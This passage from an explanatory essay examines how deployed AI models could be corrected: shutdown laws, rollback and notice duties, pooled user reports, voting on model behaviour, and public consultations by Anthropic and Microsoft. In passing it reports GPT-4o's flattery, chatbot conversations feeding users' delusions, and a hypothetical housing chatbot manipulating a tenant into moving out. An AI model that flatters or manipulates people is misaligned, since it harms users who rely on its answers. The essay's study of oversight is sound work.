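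California and the federal government may also give conflicting instructions. If California ordered a developer to shut down a model, the developer might be unable to separate Californians from other users quickly, so the order could take the model offline across the country. A federal agency that relied on the model might want it kept running. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Trahan's rewritten bill would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so stricter Californian rules would survive. The midterm elections made Congress more receptive to regulation, but Trump can still veto a bill, so states may act first. California already has other means. In the week the state published its report, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents.

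### Smaller duties for everyday faults

If officials can shut down a model only in a catastrophe, they cannot use that power when a model gives a wrong eviction deadline. A threshold low enough to cover such errors would let them shut down almost any model. Legislators could instead require developers to prepare for ordinary corrections, through three duties that each address a weakness in past cases.

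A law could require developers to give notice when an update changes a model's behaviour. The notice would include the old and new versions' results on a fixed set of tests, and would go directly to business customers whose alias is about to point to the new version. A housing association could then check the answers its tenants depend on before the switch. Such a notice would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI's required tests did not measure it, but a duty to disclose unresolved concerns from a developer's own testers might have revealed it. For urgent security repairs, the notice would have to come after the update, so that attackers did not learn of a weakness before the developer had fixed it.

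A law could also require the developer to keep the previous version ready for use. Storing the weights is cheap, since the 141 billion weights of WizardLM-2 fit on an ordinary disk. Reserving enough chips to serve everyone from the old version is expensive, so the law could give the developer a day or two to switch. Keeping the old version ready for ninety days would have been long enough for all six faults in Anthropic's postmortems, provided that the developer also preserved the old prompts, filters and serving software. Some faults take years to surface, so the law would need to require developers to keep evidence for longer than they keep a version ready.

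Finally, developers could be required to test their rollback plans. Every few months, a developer might return 1% of its traffic to the previous version while an independent observer recorded how long the switch took, what stopped working and whether any old faults came back. California's report already recommends regular outside tests of shutdown plans, and the auditors who run those tests could also observe a rollback. The report does not cover discrimination or harm to children's mental health, but its co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to test models for other harms.

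All three duties would cost money, and developers would pass some of the cost on to customers. A small company might have no spare chips to run an older version. But exempting small companies through a threshold based on revenue or training costs would exempt the maker of the housing model, and so miss the faults these duties are meant to correct. The law could instead apply where many people rely on a model for decisions about their homes, health, income or legal rights. It could let small developers meet the duty through their cloud host, which already stores and serves several versions of many models.

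## How users and affected people could start a correction

Even if the law required developers to keep the previous version of a model ready, somebody would have to demand the switch. Under the proposed shutdown laws, an official would make that demand. A lawsuit needs a claimant who already knows that a model harmed her. A tenant to whom a model gave the wrong eviction deadline may have no official acting for her and may not know that other tenants got the same answer. Researchers have proposed pooling many people's reports until they amount to evidence, and letting the public vote on how models should behave.

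### Pooling individual reports

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026), Dai, Raji and colleagues describe a permanent system for reporting on one AI product, an idea they first published in June 2025. An organisation called the administrator first decides which product the reports concern and who may file them. This can include people who don't use the product themselves, such as a user's relatives, patients whose doctor uses an AI note-taker, or people refused a loan by an algorithm.

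Each person reports her own experience and may include the conversation and some details about herself. The administrator pools the reports over time and looks for a pattern, such as a kind of harm becoming more frequent or affecting one group more than others. When a pattern meets a set condition, the administrator acts.

Dai and colleagues take the idea partly from the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Doctors had noticed cases of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academic researchers have found worrying trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from them.

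Social media sometimes pools reports by accident. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on X helped OpenAI recognise GPT-4o's flattery as a widespread problem in April 2025. Reddit users were also describing relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but these remained individual stories and led to no comparable action. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and delusions that build up slowly are also harder to fix than a bad update. An error such as a wrong eviction deadline is unlikely to spread widely enough on social media to be noticed this way.

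### Thirteen weak complaints

In the housing case, suppose a tenants' advice network runs the reporting form. The network normally receives about four reports a month from people who missed a legal deadline after consulting the chatbot. In April, the month after the update, it receives 13. The developer could dismiss any one of them. One tenant may have misread the answer, another may have asked about a different kind of notice, and a third may have kept no copy of the conversation.

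The network has set its alarm at 12 reports a month. If reports arrive independently at an average of four a month, the chance of 12 or more in one month is about 0.09%, so chance is a poor explanation for the 13 reports. Twelve of the 13 tenants rent from associations that had switched to the March version, although those associations house only half of the tenants. If the version made no difference, the probability of at least 12 of the 13 coming from that half would be about 0.2%.

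The alarm has to account for how many patterns the network monitors. If the network monitored 50 kinds of complaint, each with a 0.09% monthly chance of a false alarm, it would get a false alarm about every 22 months. Dai and colleagues discuss one of their earlier methods, which limits this risk with a statistical test designed for data that keep arriving.

The network can use the pattern to decide what to check, and anyone with access to both versions could then ask them about eviction deadlines in a few minutes. The pattern does not prove that the update caused the harm, because a newspaper story might have prompted tenants of those associations to report.

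### Who has to answer

The administrator's options for responding to a pattern of reports depend on who the administrator is. A developer that collects reports on its own model can roll the model back, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. A hospital that collects doctors' reports about an AI note-taker can change its own guidelines and press the supplier to fix the tool. An outside group can publish its findings or help someone sue.

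Outside groups have had mixed results. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users in 2020 and 2021 and found that YouTube's recommendations led to a disproportionate share of the videos users regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. FairFare, which pools pay records from rideshare drivers, contributed to legislation. Many such projects depend on grants and close when the funding ends.

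Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal does not require the developer to act. A law could combine the two American systems by pooling reports, as the vaccine system does, and requiring the developer to respond once a pattern sets off the alarm, as banks must respond to complaints. The developer might still refuse to make a change, so tenants would have social correctability only if a regulator or court could review that refusal and order one.

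### Voting on how a model behaves

Reports can establish that a model is doing harm, but some corrections also require choosing between things that different people value. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) approach such choices through social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining conflicting preferences into one decision. They find a role for collective decisions at every stage, from an AI system's first plan to its daily use.

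| Stage | What people could decide | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to build | Minimum standards, such as a limit on bias in a tool that filters job applications | Vote for a set of standards; take the median of the proposed limits |
| Training data | How much of each kind of material to use, and what to exclude | Divide the total in line with people's preferences |
| Labels for examples | Which description fits | Vote, or keep the disagreement as a range of labels |
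| Design of the model | Acceptable energy use or how explainable the model must be | Vote among workable designs, or veto the least acceptable |
| Alignment | Values the model should follow | Elect a set of values, much as voters elect a committee |
| Release | Whether the model meets the standards | A second collective decision |
| Daily use | Sources and principles for its answers | Agree on principles in advance |

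They also treat the finished system as a voting rule. It receives a question X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n people, and it produces an answer:

Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ)

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, conditions that a good rule should meet. The participation axiom requires that nobody gets a worse result by stating a preference than by staying silent. A housing chatbot would violate this axiom if a tenant mentioned that she dreaded going to court and the chatbot used this to talk her into moving out early. Unanimity requires that the system not give an answer if everybody prefers another that it could have given. Pareto efficiency extends this to cases where at least one person prefers the other answer and nobody objects to it. The majority criterion rules out an answer as long as more than half prefer another.

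Anonymity, the requirement to treat everyone equally, is more doubtful for AI. Bachmann and colleagues point out that some people have much more at stake than others, and that a system could satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone equally. Because AI answers vary, Bachmann and colleagues suggest testing how often a system breaks each axiom, but they have not yet done so.

### One choice under two voting rules

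Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether to keep a warm, flattering version of a chatbot or return to a more reserved one. Seventy slightly prefer the warm version. The other 30 strongly prefer the reserved one, because they or their relatives became dependent on the chatbot. Everyone scores both versions from 0 to 10.

| | Warm version | Reserved version |
|---|---|---|
| Score from each of the 70 | 6 | 5 |
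| Score from each of the 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Result by majority vote | 70 votes | 30 votes |
| Result by total score | 420 points | 650 points |

The warm version wins the majority vote, but the reserved version wins on points. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, when voters only state which of two options they prefer, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and lets one changed vote break a tie. Scoring gives a different result because it also counts how strongly people feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. If 26 of the 70 gave the warm version 10 and the reserved one 0, the warm version would win by 524 points to 520.

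A developer that chose the rule after seeing the scores could therefore choose the winner. Bachmann and colleagues want people to settle such questions democratically too, for instance through a council that takes expert advice and decides how much weight to give each group's preferences.

Their framework does not require a developer to hold a vote or accept the result. It does not count the developer as a stakeholder, because the developer ultimately decides what the system does. It also does not cover monitoring of released models, so it does not explain how people could call a vote after a model goes wrong.

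### What developers already invite

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles, and in 2023 it ran an experiment to learn what the public would put in one. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform, to propose more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. Software grouped participants who voted alike, and the researchers kept statements with support across the groups.

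Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories, and the two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

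The experiment showed that a developer can train a working model on rules from the public. But requiring support across groups removed the most contested questions, and Bachmann and colleagues object that the process had no formal guarantees of fairness. Anthropic also decided how to turn the statements into principles and whether to use them, and the participants could not require it to adopt any. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic said it had adopted one principle from the experiment, on disability rights.

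Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026 and accepted comments from anyone for six weeks. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reported that the code will take precedence over instructions from both business customers and users. Microsoft had already held focus groups with members of the public. In the comment period, it asked which passages were "too loose to evaluate", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also wanted views on how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

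Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reported that Microsoft planned to publish what it had learned, along with a revised code, before the end of the year. The code would then guide training from 2027. Microsoft decides which comments to adopt, and its models may not always follow the rules it adopts. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* notes that the company calls the code a "north star" and accepts that models may act differently in unfamiliar situations. Someone who persuaded Microsoft to change a rule would still need a way to report a model that broke it.

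### The ladder of participation

In 1969, the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public involvement on a ladder that runs from manipulation, through consultation, to citizen control. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) adapt the ladder to AI, with four tiers. They argue for a "Right to AI", under which everyone affected by AI systems could help govern them. At the lowest tier, people are consumers who can fill in a feedback form. At the second, a company collects public input but makes the decision itself. At the third, government sets the rules. At the highest, citizens have considerable authority, for example through assemblies that oversee how organisations use AI.

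| Mechanism | Tier | Can an affected person start it after release? | Does the result bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | Consumer | Only a user can | No |
| Anthropic's experiment; Microsoft's consultation | Company | No, the company chose the subject and the time | No |
| Reports to the developer | Company | Yes | No |
| Reports to a regulator | Government | Yes | Only if the regulator can order a correction |
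| Reports to a tenants' network | Citizens run the form, the company decides | Yes | No |
| Votes of the kind Bachmann and colleagues describe | Any, depending on who organises them | Only if the rules let people call a vote | Only if a law or contract makes the result binding |

The tiers rank arrangements by who is in charge, which only roughly indicates what a tenant can achieve. A tenants' network could fully control its reporting form and have no power over the developer, while a form on a regulator's website, a tier lower, could lead to an order. Mushkani and colleagues recognise the danger of "participation-washing", in which organisations invite people to take part but give them no real say.

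### Objections to public control

A well-organised campaign can make a small group look like the public. For example, nobody could tell from the #keep4o posts on X how many other users agreed. A representative sample protects a vote against this better than an open call for comments. Reporting systems need a different protection because the people harmed may be a minority, as the young men with heart inflammation were. Instead of siding with whoever complains most, the administrator should compare reports with the usual rate of the harm and the number of people exposed, and check whether the harm is real.

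False reports are also a danger. Dai and colleagues cite review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with hostile ratings. An administrator can check a sample of reports, request conversation records and ask the model the same questions. An alarm should therefore start an investigation, and a rollback should follow only if the investigation confirms the fault or the danger is too urgent to wait for its result.

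The choice of voting rule can also limit manipulation. If five people propose maximum error rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 50%, the average is 11.6% but the median is 2%. The fifth person could raise the average by proposing 90%, but the median would stay at 2%.

Ordinary people can help correct an AI model without technical knowledge, although critics doubt that they know enough. A tenant can report that she missed a deadline without understanding how the model was trained, and engineers can work out the repair. For technical choices, Bachmann and colleagues suggest asking people about consequences they can judge, such as energy use, or letting expert organisations represent them. Mushkani and colleagues would let communities set the aims in fields such as medicine while specialists settle the technical details. They cite *WeBuildAI*, a project in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient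 organisations designed an algorithm for allocating donations. In tests on past data, the algorithm directed more donations to organisations in poorer areas with limited access to food than the earlier human decisions had.

Users may also want something that harms other people. Many X users liked Grok's image editing, but a woman whose photograph they altered might not have had an account. Bachmann and colleagues would count her as a stakeholder, though they leave open how to identify such people and how much weight to give them. Even if everyone affected had a vote, users could outnumber the people harmed, as the 70 outnumbered the 30 in the majority vote.

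Minimum standards protect people like her better. The public could first rule out any version that undresses real people without their consent, and users could then choose among the rest. Microsoft's draft similarly sets "Absolute Constraints" that neither customers nor users can override, but Microsoft can rewrite them itself. The EU's ban on systems that undress people without their consent is law, so neither X's owner nor a vote among its users can lift it.
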